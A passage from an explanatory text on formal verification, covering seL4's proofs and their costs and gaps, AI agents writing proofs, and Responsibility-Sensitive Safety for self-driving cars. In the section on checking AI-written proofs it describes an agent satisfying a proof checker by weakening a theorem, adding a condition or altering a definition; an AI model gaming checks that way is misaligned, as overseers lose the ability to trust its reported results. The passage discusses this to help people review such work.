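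seL4 contains no AI, but it covers a layer that AI containment depends on. Moon and Varshney's proof about an agent framework, for example, left out bugs in the operating system underneath. It is also a favourable case for the safety bubble, because a kernel has a small and well-defined job.

### How a kernel separates programs

A kernel is the software that runs in the processor's privileged mode. Other programs depend on it for memory, processor time and communication with each other. It has unrestricted access to the machine, so a single bug in it can do arbitrary damage. A *microkernel* such as seL4 limits this risk by keeping as much code as possible out of privileged mode, so that even device drivers run as ordinary programs.

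Suppose the computer that runs the water tank has three programs. A controller opens and shuts the valve, a web server shows the owner the water level on her phone, and an alarm program stores a secret code. The web server is exposed to the internet, so an attacker may well take it over. The owner wants to be sure that an attacker who does so still can't control the valve or get the code.

seL4 separates the programs by means of *capabilities*, tokens that each give a program a particular right over a particular object. The controller has a capability for the valve, and another for writing the water level to a page of memory. The web server has a capability for reading that page and nothing else. If the attacker's code asks the kernel to open the valve, the kernel finds no capability for it and returns an error. Programs can make only six kinds of request to seL4. Five of them require a capability,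 and the sixth just gives up processor time.

### From the specification to the binary

Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe the kernel at four levels of detail:

- The *abstract specification* states what each request does, without stating how.
- The *executable specification* adds the data structures and algorithms. The team wrote a prototype in the programming language Haskell and translated it automatically into Isabelle/HOL, the program that checks their proofs.
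- The *C code* is the kernel itself, which the team wrote by hand for speed.
- The *binary* is the list of machine instructions that the processor runs.

The proof connects each level to the one above it by *refinement*, the technique that Moon and Varshney also used. Let c be a state of the more detailed level and a the corresponding state of the more abstract one. The team had to show that:

if c can change to c′, then a can change to some a′ that corresponds to c′

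The detailed level therefore cannot do anything that the abstract level rules out. Chaining these results let the team prove many properties of the C code by proving them for the short abstract specification.

Most of the work went into proving more than 150 *invariants*, statements that are true before and after every request. Two of them let the kernel quickly check that a piece of memory is safe to reuse after an object is deleted. Nothing may still refer to what was there, but searching the whole memory for references would be slow. The kernel only checks whether the capability for that piece has any descendants in a tree that records which capability came from which. The first invariant is that every object in use has a capability somewhere. The second is that any capability for an object in that piece of memory descends from the capability for the piece itself. If that capability has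 no descendants, then no objects there are in use.

If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes, enters an infinite loop or follows an invalid pointer, and an attacker can't subvert it with malformed requests or a buffer overflow.

Proving that the binary matches the C code removes the need to trust the compiler. The team first tried CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, but the verified kernel crashed because their build files relied on behaviour specific to GCC, their usual compiler. They later compared GCC's binary with the C code, one function at a time, using automatic solvers and a model of the ARM instruction set that other researchers had tested against real chips. The comparison succeeded for every function in the original proof at a moderate level of optimisation, and for 214 of 266 functions at the level the team normally used. The kernel is typically 15–25%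 slower at the moderate level.

### Integrity and confidentiality

A kernel that perfectly implements a bad specification is still unsafe. The team therefore proved that the specification enforces an access policy, which states what each program may do to each part of the system. Two theorems concern changes:

- *Authority confinement*: if the programs' rights are within the policy before a request, they are within it afterwards.
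- *Integrity*: a request changes only what the policy allows the program that made it to change.

In the tank example, these theorems cover every program an attacker could run in place of the web server, just as Moon and Varshney's proof covered every action an AI could return. The integrity theorem allows more changes than the kernel can actually make, but none of the changes it allows opens the valve.

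*Confidentiality* is harder to state, because reading a secret leaves no visible change. The theorem compares two imaginary runs of the machine that differ only in the alarm code, say 4821 in one and 7390 in the other. If everything the web server can observe is the same in both runs, it cannot learn the code. The policy must also rule out indirect routes from the alarm program to the web server, such as one through the controller.

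seL4's original scheduler did not guarantee this, because its choice of which program to run next could depend on what other programs were doing. The team replaced it with a fixed rotation between groups of programs. They also had to remove choices that the abstract specification had left open. If a specification permits two outcomes, code can satisfy it and still leak a secret by choosing between them according to the secret. This rewriting, with the repairs it required to earlier proofs, took 18.5 person-months, almost as long as the confidentiality proof itself.

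### What the proof cost and what it found

In 2009, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which corresponds closely to machine instructions. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C code and was 200,000 lines long, or about 3,500 printed pages, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. By 2014, the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines. Klein and colleagues report the following effort, partly from weekly records and partly from estimates.

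| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General proof tools and libraries | 9 |
| Writing the abstract and executable specifications | 0.6 |
| Proof from abstract to executable specification | 8 |
| Proof from executable specification to C | 3 |
| Proof for a faster route for messages between programs | 0.4 |
| Authority confinement and integrity | 0.6 |
| Confidentiality, including the changes to the kernel and its specification | 3.4 |
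| Proof from C to binary | 2 |
| Specification and proof for setting up systems on the kernel | 2 |

The seL4 proofs and specifications took 29 person-years, about 13 times the effort of building the kernel. The original correctness proof took about nine times the effort of building it. A 2012 article put the cost at 25 times that of unverified software, but a contributor to the seL4 mailing list could not trace the figure and suggested that it came from a misreading of the project's total of 25 person-years.

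A second team would need less effort, since the tools now exist. Klein and colleagues estimate 8 person-years for another kernel of this size and its correctness proof. They describe this as about twice the effort of ordinary software, based on a standard formula's estimate of 4 person-years. It is nearly four times the 2.2 person-years that seL4 actually took to build.

Student projects and an early port to another processor had already revealed 16 defects in the C code. The proof revealed another 144. Most were simple mistakes, such as misreading the specification. In one case, the code checked for an empty value, but the interrupt hardware returns a special number to mean "no interrupt". Work on the specifications exposed deeper errors, including missing checks on what programs send to the kernel. Many of these errors could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

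### What the theorems take for granted

The kernel's trusted base in 2014 contained:

- the hardware;
- the assembly code, including the part that saves one program's state and restores another's;
- 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel;
- the management of the processor's caches and address-translation tables;
- the tool, the solvers and the ARM model for the proof about the binary.

The security theorems also depend on how the system is set up. Whoever sets it up must give each program only the rights the policy allows. The team designed a program that does this automatically and proved its design correct, but not its C code. Devices must not write directly to memory, because that would bypass the kernel. Confidentiality also requires all interrupts except the timer's to be off, so drivers must repeatedly check whether a device needs attention.

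Hardware can also differ from its model. One development board often produced interrupts that were supposed to be blocked. Under the model, blocked interrupts never arrive, so code to handle them is useless and a programmer should delete it. Klein and colleagues note that a small change to the model would include these interrupts and let them prove that the kernel handles them correctly.

The most serious gap is the *timing channel*, which lets one program learn about another's secrets from how long its own memory reads take. Suppose the alarm program reads different parts of a table depending on the digits of its code. Each read brings data into the *cache*, a small, fast memory that all the programs share, and pushes out some of the web server's data. When the web server next runs, it times its own reads. From the slow ones it can tell which data the alarm program pushed out, and so learn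 something about the code while reading only memory it is allowed to read.

Spectre, a family of attacks made public in January 2018, makes timing channels much more dangerous. Modern processors guess which instructions a program will need next and run them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in the cache. An attacker can induce wrong guesses that make the processor handle secret data, then recover the data by timing memory reads.

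The confidentiality theorem is still true after Spectre. In the two imaginary runs, the memory and registers that the web server can read are still identical. Only the duration of its reads differs, and the model does not include time. Klein and colleagues had warned four years earlier that the theorem covered neither timing channels nor the state of the caches. They list three ways a security proof can fail: the logic is faulty, the assumptions are unrealistic, or the property does not mean what people thought. Timing channels are an example of the third. An owner who took "confidentiality" to mean that nobody could learn her alarm code would be wrong.

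The theorem was still useful. It rules out leaks to a program that cannot measure time, and a reviewer can tell from its exact statement where to look for the remaining channels. But repairing or rechecking the existing proof would not have closed this gap, because the gap was in the model.

### The price of a change

After every change to the code, a computer rechecks all the proofs and reports which parts no longer work. People then repair those parts. How much work this takes depends less on the size of the change than on how many invariants it affects.

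| Change | Effort to build | Effort to re-prove |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | about 1 day | 2–3 days |
| New request that combines existing ones | 1 day | about a week at most |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
| Single-use capabilities for replying to a message | under 5% of the code | about 1 person-year |

The reply capabilities took a lot of work to verify because the kernel creates and deletes them while messages are being exchanged, and the old proof relied on tight restrictions on when it could do either. Some properties the new proof needed turned out to be false, so the team had to change invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel.

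Adding a feature to seL4 can still require changes to several proofs. In July 2025, the seL4 proof repository recorded the addition of a new kind of capability, for sending a type of interrupt signal on Arm processors. This addition required updates to the proofs about access control, information flow and system set-up. One of these updates was for RISC-V, a different family of processors.

The effort of updating the proof after a change also affects what the team chooses to verify. By 2014, the fastest verified way to pass a message took 227 processor cycles, against 188 for the best unverified version. Klein and colleagues saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster version, but the gains were small and specific to particular processors, so the work might not be worthwhile.

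Klein and colleagues note that verification removes the need to fix implementation bugs in the kernel. Those repairs are a routine expense for unverified software, so a fair account of the proof's upkeep should subtract their cost.

### Coverage and funding

"seL4 is verified" is true only of particular combinations of processor and settings. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* listed these in May 2026.

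| Configuration | Functional correctness | Integrity and confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, Sabre Lite board | Complete | Both complete |
| 32-bit Arm, i.MX8MM board | Complete | Not listed |
| 32-bit Arm with support for virtual machines, two boards | Complete | Not listed |
| 64-bit Arm | Complete | Integrity in progress |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Complete except the fast message route | Both complete |
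| 64-bit x86 | Complete without the fast message route | Not listed |
| Real-time version, 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V | Design complete, C code in progress | Not listed |

*Functional correctness* means that the C code matches its specification. The proof extends to the compiled binary on 32-bit Arm and 64-bit RISC-V, according to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*. seL4 on x86 processors, which most servers and many laptops use, has neither the security theorems nor the proof about the binary. The proofs do not cover the start-up code, debugging features or the hardware that restricts which memory a device can reach in any configuration.

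Bugs outside these limits can be severe. The seL4 project's change log describes a critical bug in versions 12.0.0 and 12.1.0 that let a program with the right kind of access crash the entire system. It affected only unverified configurations, on Arm processors with several cores and support for virtual machines. This is good evidence for the proof, but it also shows that using seL4 doesn't guarantee the proof's protection. June Andronick, a leader of the verification work, explains in her talk *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that people who have downloaded seL4 do not necessarily have a verified kernel, and that a verified kernel does not make the whole system verified.

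Funding largely determines which gaps in the proofs are closed. The Australian government paid for much of the original research, and some of the people who led it later founded Proofcraft, a company that sells verification work. In July 2025, a Proofcraft engineer who had co-written the 2014 paper was still reorganising parts of the proofs. According to a 2022 presentation on the verification roadmap, Proofcraft had funding for the invariants on 64-bit Arm, but still needed money for both refinement proofs and everything that builds on them. It had enough to begin the C proof for the real-time version, but not to finish it. By May 2026, the functional correctness proof for 64-bit Arm was complete, while the real-time version's C proof was still in progress.

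Everyone who uses a processor benefits from a proof about it, whoever paid for the proof. This makes proofs hard to fund, because each company has a reason to wait for another to pay. seL4's source code and proofs are open, so anyone can rerun the checks. Other teams can reuse the tools, which took 9 person-years to build, and the correctness proof made later proofs much less work. Klein and colleagues estimate that proving integrity directly on the C code would have taken about ten times as long. AI researchers benefit too. *PROMISE* (2026) used 223 seL4 theorems to test an automatic proof generator, partly because the project is large, difficult and actively maintained.

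Among outsiders, people who build systems on seL4 carry the main burden. They have to choose a verified configuration, write the access policy, keep devices from bypassing the kernel and accept slower drivers if they need confidentiality. They could avoid some of this work with an ordinary kernel, but would have no proof about it. People who use the finished product can't easily tell whether the builders did this work.

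### AI-written proofs

AI could make proofs easier to maintain. Tweag (2026), a software consultancy, calls maintenance one of the biggest burdens of formal proofs, and found an AI agent helpful for small repairs such as adding a missing lemma in another file. In *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, the developers of F*, a programming language designed for proofs, report that agents have been able to write hundreds of thousands of lines of programs and proofs since late 2025.

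Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried AI-written proofs on seL4 itself in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*. They broke existing seL4 proofs into about 200,000 steps, used a language model to explain each step, and trained a second model on the results. With 7 billion parameters, the second model is small enough for engineers to run on their own computers. Given a theorem and some background, it writes a complete proof, which Isabelle then checks. The researchers kept the test theorems out of the training data.

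The model proved 341 of 660 theorems, or 52%, with up to 256 attempts at each. With five attempts, it proved 37%. Among categories with more than one theorem, it did best on system setup, where it proved 72%. It proved 43% of the theorems about confidentiality, and only 13 of the 46 from the proof connecting the specification to the C code.

These results do not mean that AI could have done half the work on seL4, because people had already stated every theorem and the model received the definitions and lemmas that the human proof had used. On one group of 105 theorems, it proved 57 with this help and 24 without it. The successful proofs were short, at about two steps each (670 in total). The researchers also tested the model on a finished set of theorems, but a maintainer often has to find new invariants after a change makes the old ones false.

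Agents built on larger models have taken on longer tasks. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) introduced AutoRocq, an agent that consults the Rocq proof checker as it works. AutoRocq proved 12 lemmas about memory-management code in the Linux kernel, while earlier methods proved 2 to 10. *ProofCoder* (2026) reports that an agent with more freedom in how it searches for proofs did better than AutoRocq.

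In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler*, Zoe Paraskevopoulou describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, proved that one stage of a compiler preserves the meaning of programs. She guided the agent but wrote none of the proof code. The agent adapted a proof about a related stage, which human experts had taken several months to write. The new proof took a few days, according to *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026).

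The CertiGC work is closer to the kind of repair that made reply capabilities so laborious. CertiGC is a verified garbage collector, a program that frees memory no longer in use. Its original proof did not cover data that a program changes after creating it, and adding such data broke an important invariant. OpenAI's Codex agent edited the proofs, ran the checker, diagnosed errors and proposed lemmas. The paper describes this as supervised maintenance and does not claim that the agent could work alone.

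Agents may greatly reduce the labour of verification. Daniel Vaughan's *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) summarises a study by Tobias Philipp in which an agent wrote 77,700 lines of verified security software, with 20 to 40 times less human effort than verification by hand. If the same ratio applied to seL4, re-proving the kernel after the reply-capability change would have taken one person one to three weeks instead of a year. It is doubtful that the ratio would apply, because Philipp's software relied on a tool that finds many proofs automatically, while seL4's proofs needed much more human guidance. The proofs in his study also failed to catch several critical defects.

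### What is left for people to check

An agent can satisfy a checker by proving the wrong thing. Suppose a plumber fits the tank with a wider valve that lets in 7 cm a minute. If the owner asks an agent to repair the proof, the agent could add the condition "if the inflow is at most 4 cm a minute". The proof would pass, but it would no longer apply to the tank. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* warns that a weaker theorem, an extra condition or an altered specification can go unnoticed.

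After the repair, someone has to compare the theorem's wording with the original and also review the definitions it uses, because the agent may have changed a definition.

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes many Claude Code agents working in parallel on a proof to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system. The agents write specifications for individual parts of the kernel. People do not have to trust these fully, because the parts must fit together to prove one theorem about the whole system, and the checker rejects the proof if two specifications conflict. An automatic check also lists every axiom the theorem depends on. People therefore have less to review and can concentrate on the theorem, its definitions and the axioms.

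They also have to decide whether the theorem describes what users need, and testing still helps with that. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) presents a system that tests an AI-written compiler even though the compiler has been formally verified. When the system finds a defect, it repairs the code or the formal definition of what programs mean, and updates the proofs automatically.

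Researchers are also trying to automate the writing of specifications. *Pre-QED* (2026) proposes using a piece of software's code and documentation to generate a specification that describes all the permitted ways to use it. This could save a lot of work, but if the code or documentation is wrong, the specification may contain the same mistake.

Writing the two main specifications took only 0.6 of seL4's 29 person-years, so most of the effort would shrink if proofs took less work. The proofs could also cover much more of the kernel. Klein and colleagues say that they left out the start-up and assembly code because of limited resources, not because the method cannot handle them. The missing security proofs for x86 could be added in the same way.

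To include timing channels in a proof, somebody has to find out how a particular chip's caches and speculative execution behave, which the manufacturer may not have fully documented. An AI agent that can prove theorems about a model of the chip still cannot deduce undocumented features from that model.

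## Self-driving cars: a guarantee that depends on other road users

Unlike a kernel, which decides what every program on it may do, a self-driving car can't control the people around it, so a guarantee about its driving has to assume something about how they behave. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of mathematical driving rules that states these assumptions explicitly. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which makes self-driving and driver-assistance technology, proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). A car that follows the rules should never cause a crash, though it may still be involved in one.

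In 2024, David Manheim, an advocate of provable safety, built on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). He wanted to show that proofs can be useful for a machine that moves among people, and he made no claim about AI safety in general.

### Why Mobileye wanted a proof

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought it hopeless to demonstrate safety against rare events by counting the miles a self-driving car has driven, though developers often argue this way. They estimated that a human driver has about a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident per hour, and assumed that society would want a machine to be a thousand times safer. To demonstrate a risk of one in a billion per hour, a company would need about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles an hour. Even then, a car with exactly that risk would have about a 37% chance of completing those hours without a fatal accident,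 so its record could match that of a perfect car.

Any change to the driving software would restart the count. Simulation doesn't avoid the problem, because the developer would have to show that the simulator reproduces how people react, even to odd manoeuvres that nobody thought to simulate. A proof about driving rules, however, still holds after a software update as long as the new software follows those rules.

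### The rules

RSS is a mathematical reading of the *duty of care*, the legal principle that people should take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. In ordinary language, the car must:

- stay far enough behind the car in front to avoid hitting it;
- leave enough room when it changes lanes;
- give way to a car that is stuck in a junction, even if its own light is green;
- take care where something blocks its view;
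- avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another.

RSS defines when a situation becomes dangerous and how a car must then behave, called the *proper response*. Two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, and the response depends on which of these distances became unsafe last. If one car is behind another in the same lane, they are already close sideways, so the rear car has to brake. If they are side by side, they have to stop moving towards each other.

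### The minimum following distance

Suppose a self-driving car follows another car along a single lane, and the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car takes a moment to respond and, in the worst case, is still speeding up during that moment. It then brakes until it stops. The smallest gap that prevents a collision is:

d = v_r·t + a·t²/2 + (v_r + a·t)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

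If the result is negative, d is zero. The symbols are:

- v_r and v_f, the speeds of the rear and front cars;
- t, the rear car's response time;
- a, the rear car's greatest possible acceleration during that time;
- b_min, the weakest braking that the rear car will apply after it responds;
- b_max, the hardest braking that the rear car expects from the front car.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers while it responds. Its speed is then v_r + a·t. A car braking at rate b from speed v travels v²/(2b) before it stops, so the third term is the rear car's braking distance and the last is the front car's.

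The formula uses only the positions where the two cars stop. This is enough because b_min is smaller than b_max, so once the front car has slowed to the rear car's speed, it stays slower and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

An argument like the one for the water tank extends this to a whole journey. As soon as the gap falls below d, the rear car makes the proper response. The formula shows that the rear car won't hit the front car before either the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. If it has stopped, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. So however many dangerous episodes there are, each starts from a safe gap and ends without a collision.

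As an illustration, let both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with t = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². Then:

d = 12.5 + 0.4 + 87.8 − 39.1 ≈ 62 m

| Change to the illustrative values | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 62 m |
| Worn brakes or a wet road (b_min = 3) | 91 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 69 m |
| Front car could stop instantly (b_max unlimited) | 101 m |
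| Response time of 1.5 s | 111 m |
| Rear car can count on braking as hard as the front car (b_min = 8) | 18 m |

Most of the 62 m comes from assuming that the car in front might brake harder than the self-driving car will. At 25 m/s, the self-driving car takes about 2.5 seconds to cover that distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that highway drivers often keep a gap of much less than 1.5 seconds. Other drivers would therefore keep moving into the gap, and the self-driving car would have to drop back each time.

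### What the formula demands of the world

Each value in the formula depends on something outside the proof. The response time depends on the car's computer and sensors, and the sensors must also measure the gap and both speeds correctly. The value of b_min depends on the tyres, the brakes and the road surface. A fleet operator can replace the tyres but relies on a road authority to salt icy roads. The value of b_max depends on the brakes of somebody else's car, which the rear car cannot inspect. The simple version of the proof also assumes that the front car never reverses.

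Suppose the self-driving car keeps a 62 m gap, based on braking at 4 m/s², but the wet road allows only 3 m/s². If the car in front brakes at 8 m/s² and stops, in the worst case the self-driving car hits it at about 13 m/s (48 km/h), half its speed when it began to brake.

A wet road usually weakens the front car's braking too. With b_min at 3 and b_max at 6, the minimum distance would be about 78 m instead of 91 m. But the rear car can use the lower b_max only if it can rule out that the front car is on a dry patch or has much better tyres.

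According to *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019), this kind of variation makes it hard to keep a car safe while letting it drive normally. A single set of worst-case values for all conditions would make the car far too cautious in good weather. If the car instead uses different values for different conditions, the guarantee depends on the car choosing the right set for the road it is on.

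Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, because these values determine what drivers may assume about one another. A higher b_max makes the assumption more likely to be true but slows traffic.

### Not to blame and not in a crash

No driving rule can prevent every crash. A car surrounded by others on a highway cannot stop one of them from hitting it, and it could avoid such situations only by staying parked. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) therefore guarantees that a car will not be *responsible* for a crash, meaning that it will not fail to make the proper response. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that no collisions occur if all road users, including pedestrians, comply with the rules, a result they call "utopia".

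Under these definitions, a crash may be nobody's responsibility. For example, suppose a car is following another at a safe distance when the front car swerves at the last moment around a stationary car. The follower has no room to swerve or stop, so it hits the stationary car and injures the people inside. RSS allows the follower to assume that the front car will not approach a stationary car too fast, so the follower is not responsible. The front car broke the rules but wasn't in the crash.

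How much of this remaining risk each group bears depends on the car's assumptions. On some roads with pavements, a car may assume that a person standing on the pavement will not suddenly run into the road. It may also assume a maximum speed for pedestrians hidden behind parked vehicles. If that maximum is set higher, the car has to pass parked vehicles more slowly, but if it is set lower, a child who runs out is in more danger. A cyclist who swerves around a pothole may also move sideways faster than the car assumes.

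An over-cautious car shifts risk onto the people behind it. If it brakes hard for a harmless object, a driver following too closely may hit the car and be responsible under the rules. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves warn that overly defensive cars would confuse other drivers and block traffic.

In January 2026, a robotaxi from Alphabet's Waymo struck a child in Santa Monica who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) relays Waymo's account that the car slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child. Waymo said an attentive human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. The child had minor injuries, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help* (2026). Under RSS, the car's responsibility would depend partly on what running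 speed is reasonable to assume for a hidden child near a school.

Manheim's article first claimed that, if everyone followed the rules, RSS cars would *have* accidents only when their sensors were wrong. A critic objected that a car might also misjudge a slippery road or the layout of a junction, and that real pedestrians don't follow RSS. Manheim changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out and for freak events such as lightning. He argued that a system required to prevent all harm around it would need to control everyone else's actions. This is a good reason to accept a narrower guarantee for cars, but the choice of assumptions then matters a great deal to people outside the car.

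Another reader pointed to a Mobileye document that presented RSS partly as a way to protect carmakers from unwarranted liability. Carmakers' interest in that protection is a reason for someone else to set the values in the rules, though it doesn't make the rules wrong.

### RSS in standards

IEEE, an engineers' association that publishes technical standards, began work on a standard for the assumptions behind automated driving. The chip company Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, offered Mobileye's RSS as the starting point, according to Tom's Hardware's *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS*. The resulting standard, IEEE 2846 (IEEE, 2022), sets out a minimum list of assumptions and foreseeable scenarios that developers must consider in their safety models.

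IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), a set of slides from the working group, describes two approaches to what a driver should expect of a pedestrian beside the road. The driver could assume that the pedestrian may jump into the road at any moment, or could expect only what is reasonably foreseeable from experience. IEEE based the standard on reasonable foreseeability.

IEEE 2846 does not require developers to use RSS. In Fierce Sensors' *New safety standard governs self-driving cars*, Intel's Jack Weast describes the standard as a technology-neutral baseline from which governments can develop rules suited to local conditions. The IEEE working group has since completed IEEE 3321-2024, which gives guidance on using the standard, and IEEE 2846a-2025, an amendment that covers additional scenarios and road users.

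The standard partly addresses Li and colleagues' complaint that researchers rarely state their assumptions in a usable form. However, considering an assumption about braking does not prove that a car's brakes and software meet it.

Mobileye's *Vision Zero* (2019) also proposes making the assumptions about other drivers more accurate by fitting human-driven cars with an automatic braking system that follows a version of RSS. If more cars had this system, more of the traffic would comply with the rules. That would strengthen the self-driving car's guarantee, but somebody would have to pay for the equipment in the human-driven cars.

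### Manheim's layers

Manheim's proposal combines three kinds of assurance:

1. A verified kernel like seL4 runs the car's software and can put a firm limit on how long a computation takes.
2. Engineers measure how often the sensors fail and use error detection and spare sensors to reduce the risk. They also apply formal methods to the software that interprets the sensor data.
3. A proof shows that the car does only what RSS allows, provided that the sensor data are correct.

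If all three layers succeed, the risk that the car causes a crash has a known limit. The first and third layers can use proof, while the second relies mainly on measured failure rates.

The reliability of sensors is easier to measure if several of them work independently. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose at least two independent systems for detecting each object. They claim that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving data is then enough to reach the target of one fatality in a billion hours. As a simplified example, if each of two systems fails in one hour out of 32,000 and the failures are independent, both fail together in about one hour out of a billion.

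The calculation is very sensitive to shared causes. If one failure in a hundred comes from something that blinds both systems, such as dense fog, they fail together about once in 3.2 million hours, more than 300 times as often as if their failures were independent.

A neural network usually does the driving, and nobody knows how to prove that such a network follows RSS in every situation. Manheim mainly proposes a gatekeeper that enforces the rules. He also suggests training a simpler, readable model to imitate the network, or building the driving system from parts that engineers can verify separately.

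*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a gatekeeper with a simple backup controller, like the one for the water tank. The backup takes over when the distance becomes unsafe under RSS and carries out the proper response. The driving system regains control once the car has a comfortable margin again.

One reader thought a gatekeeper would either restrict the car so much that it couldn't drive well or allow actions that nobody could prove safe. Manheim replied that most rules are simple to check, since the gatekeeper mainly has to limit speed and enforce distances. He conceded that avoiding other people's mistakes is the hardest rule, but said the car doesn't generally need to follow it to avoid being at fault. His reply is convincing when the car is following another, because that check is a single formula. A crowded junction with an officer directing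 traffic is much harder, because the gatekeeper first has to know which rule applies.

Researchers have made progress on the easier part, the rules for motion. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) pointed out that nobody could derive the logical consequences of Mobileye's RSS rules because Mobileye had not stated them in formal logic. The paper then expressed the rules as obligations and permissions. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine computer decisions with physical motion, to prove that RSS prevents lengthwise collisions. It then carried the proof over to Python code and tested that code in simulation, with monitors to detect when the simulated cars depart from the model. Neither result covers the perception of real roads.

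### Can anyone prove safety in an open world?

The machine-learning researcher who recommended Leveson's book to Manheim doubted that engineers could treat perception like a brake or an engine. Engineers know how brakes fail and can estimate how often, but a perception system also encounters things nobody prepared it for. If its training data include plenty of rainy streets, it can estimate its error rate in rain. But it can't be cautious about something new unless it detects that the thing is new, and it may represent an unfamiliar object in the same way as a familiar one. The researcher thought nobody could guarantee that it would tell them apart.

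The car also has to predict what other road users will do. Toddlers, deer and kangaroos move in very different ways, and companies keep selling new kinds of personal transport. The researcher concluded that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because a proof would require perfect knowledge of what the system doesn't know.

Manheim agreed with this as a general statement but denied that it defeats his narrower aim. He compared it to computer security, where a proof that a program has no buffer overflows is worth having even though it won't stop a fraudster from talking an employee into revealing a password. He also supports research into reasoning methods that allow for the possibility that all of the system's hypotheses are false.

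This is a good defence of the proof about distances, since a kangaroo on the road doesn't change how a car brakes, but a weaker defence of the claim that the car will not cause a crash. A car that fails to recognise an obvious obstacle is at fault in the ordinary sense, even if its planning software handled the data it received correctly. Manheim's guarantee assumes correct sensor data, and novel objects can make that assumption false. How much this matters in practice depends on how often the assumption fails, which people can learn from cars in use.

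### The people behind driverless cars

Waymo has the leading fleet of driverless taxis. Its record shows what work a driverless fleet needs and where the fleet's assumptions fail, but it doesn't test RSS, because RSS is Mobileye's model.

Waymo's own safety figures are encouraging. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) reports the company's claim that its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, and 92% fewer that injure a pedestrian. An analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that the company's crash rate per mile was falling. But the number of accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew. Whether the city's roads became safer overall depends on what the rides replaced, which could be trips with human drivers,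 bus journeys or trips people would not otherwise have made.

Driverless cars also depend on remote staff, who advise a car when it is unsure what to do. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about this work. All seven refused to disclose how often their cars need help, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how much of the cars' safety depends on these people.

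Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Cruise, another robotaxi company, had 1.5 workers per car, and its cars needed their help every 2 to 5 km, according to older figures cited in Guillaud's *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis* (2026). The two companies may not have counted the same jobs, so the difference is only a rough sign of progress. Guillaud also describes the depot workers who clean, update and retrieve Waymo's cars.

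Half of Waymo's remote workforce is overseas, in the Philippines according to The Straits Times. Messages between these workers and the cars take 250 milliseconds each way, compared with 150 for staff in the US. This delay matters less than it would for a remote driver, because the agents give advice and don't steer. Wrong advice can matter more. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus after an agent gave it incorrect information, although all seven companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. In Manheim's scheme, a remote agent would be another source of data for the car, and engineers would need to know how often that source is wrong.

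A car that loses contact with its remote staff can pull over and wait. This protects the passengers but can cause problems for other people. IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026) recounts that robotaxis stopped in traffic and caused gridlock during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. On 4 July 2026, fireworks confused the cars, and traffic jams drained many of their batteries, which made the jams worse. The city's mayor then urged Congress to regulate where driverless cars may stop, according to Guillaud.

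### Maps, limits and recalls

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio, and the water swept it into a creek. Crews recovered it four days later, according to WSOC-TV's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). The software had recognised the water and slowed the car, but IBTimes UK reports that it still let the car drive in. The fault lay in how the software responded to a hazard it had already found, so better recognition of novelty would not have prevented the accident. A proof of RSS might not have prevented it either, since the five rules concern other road users and none covers standing water.

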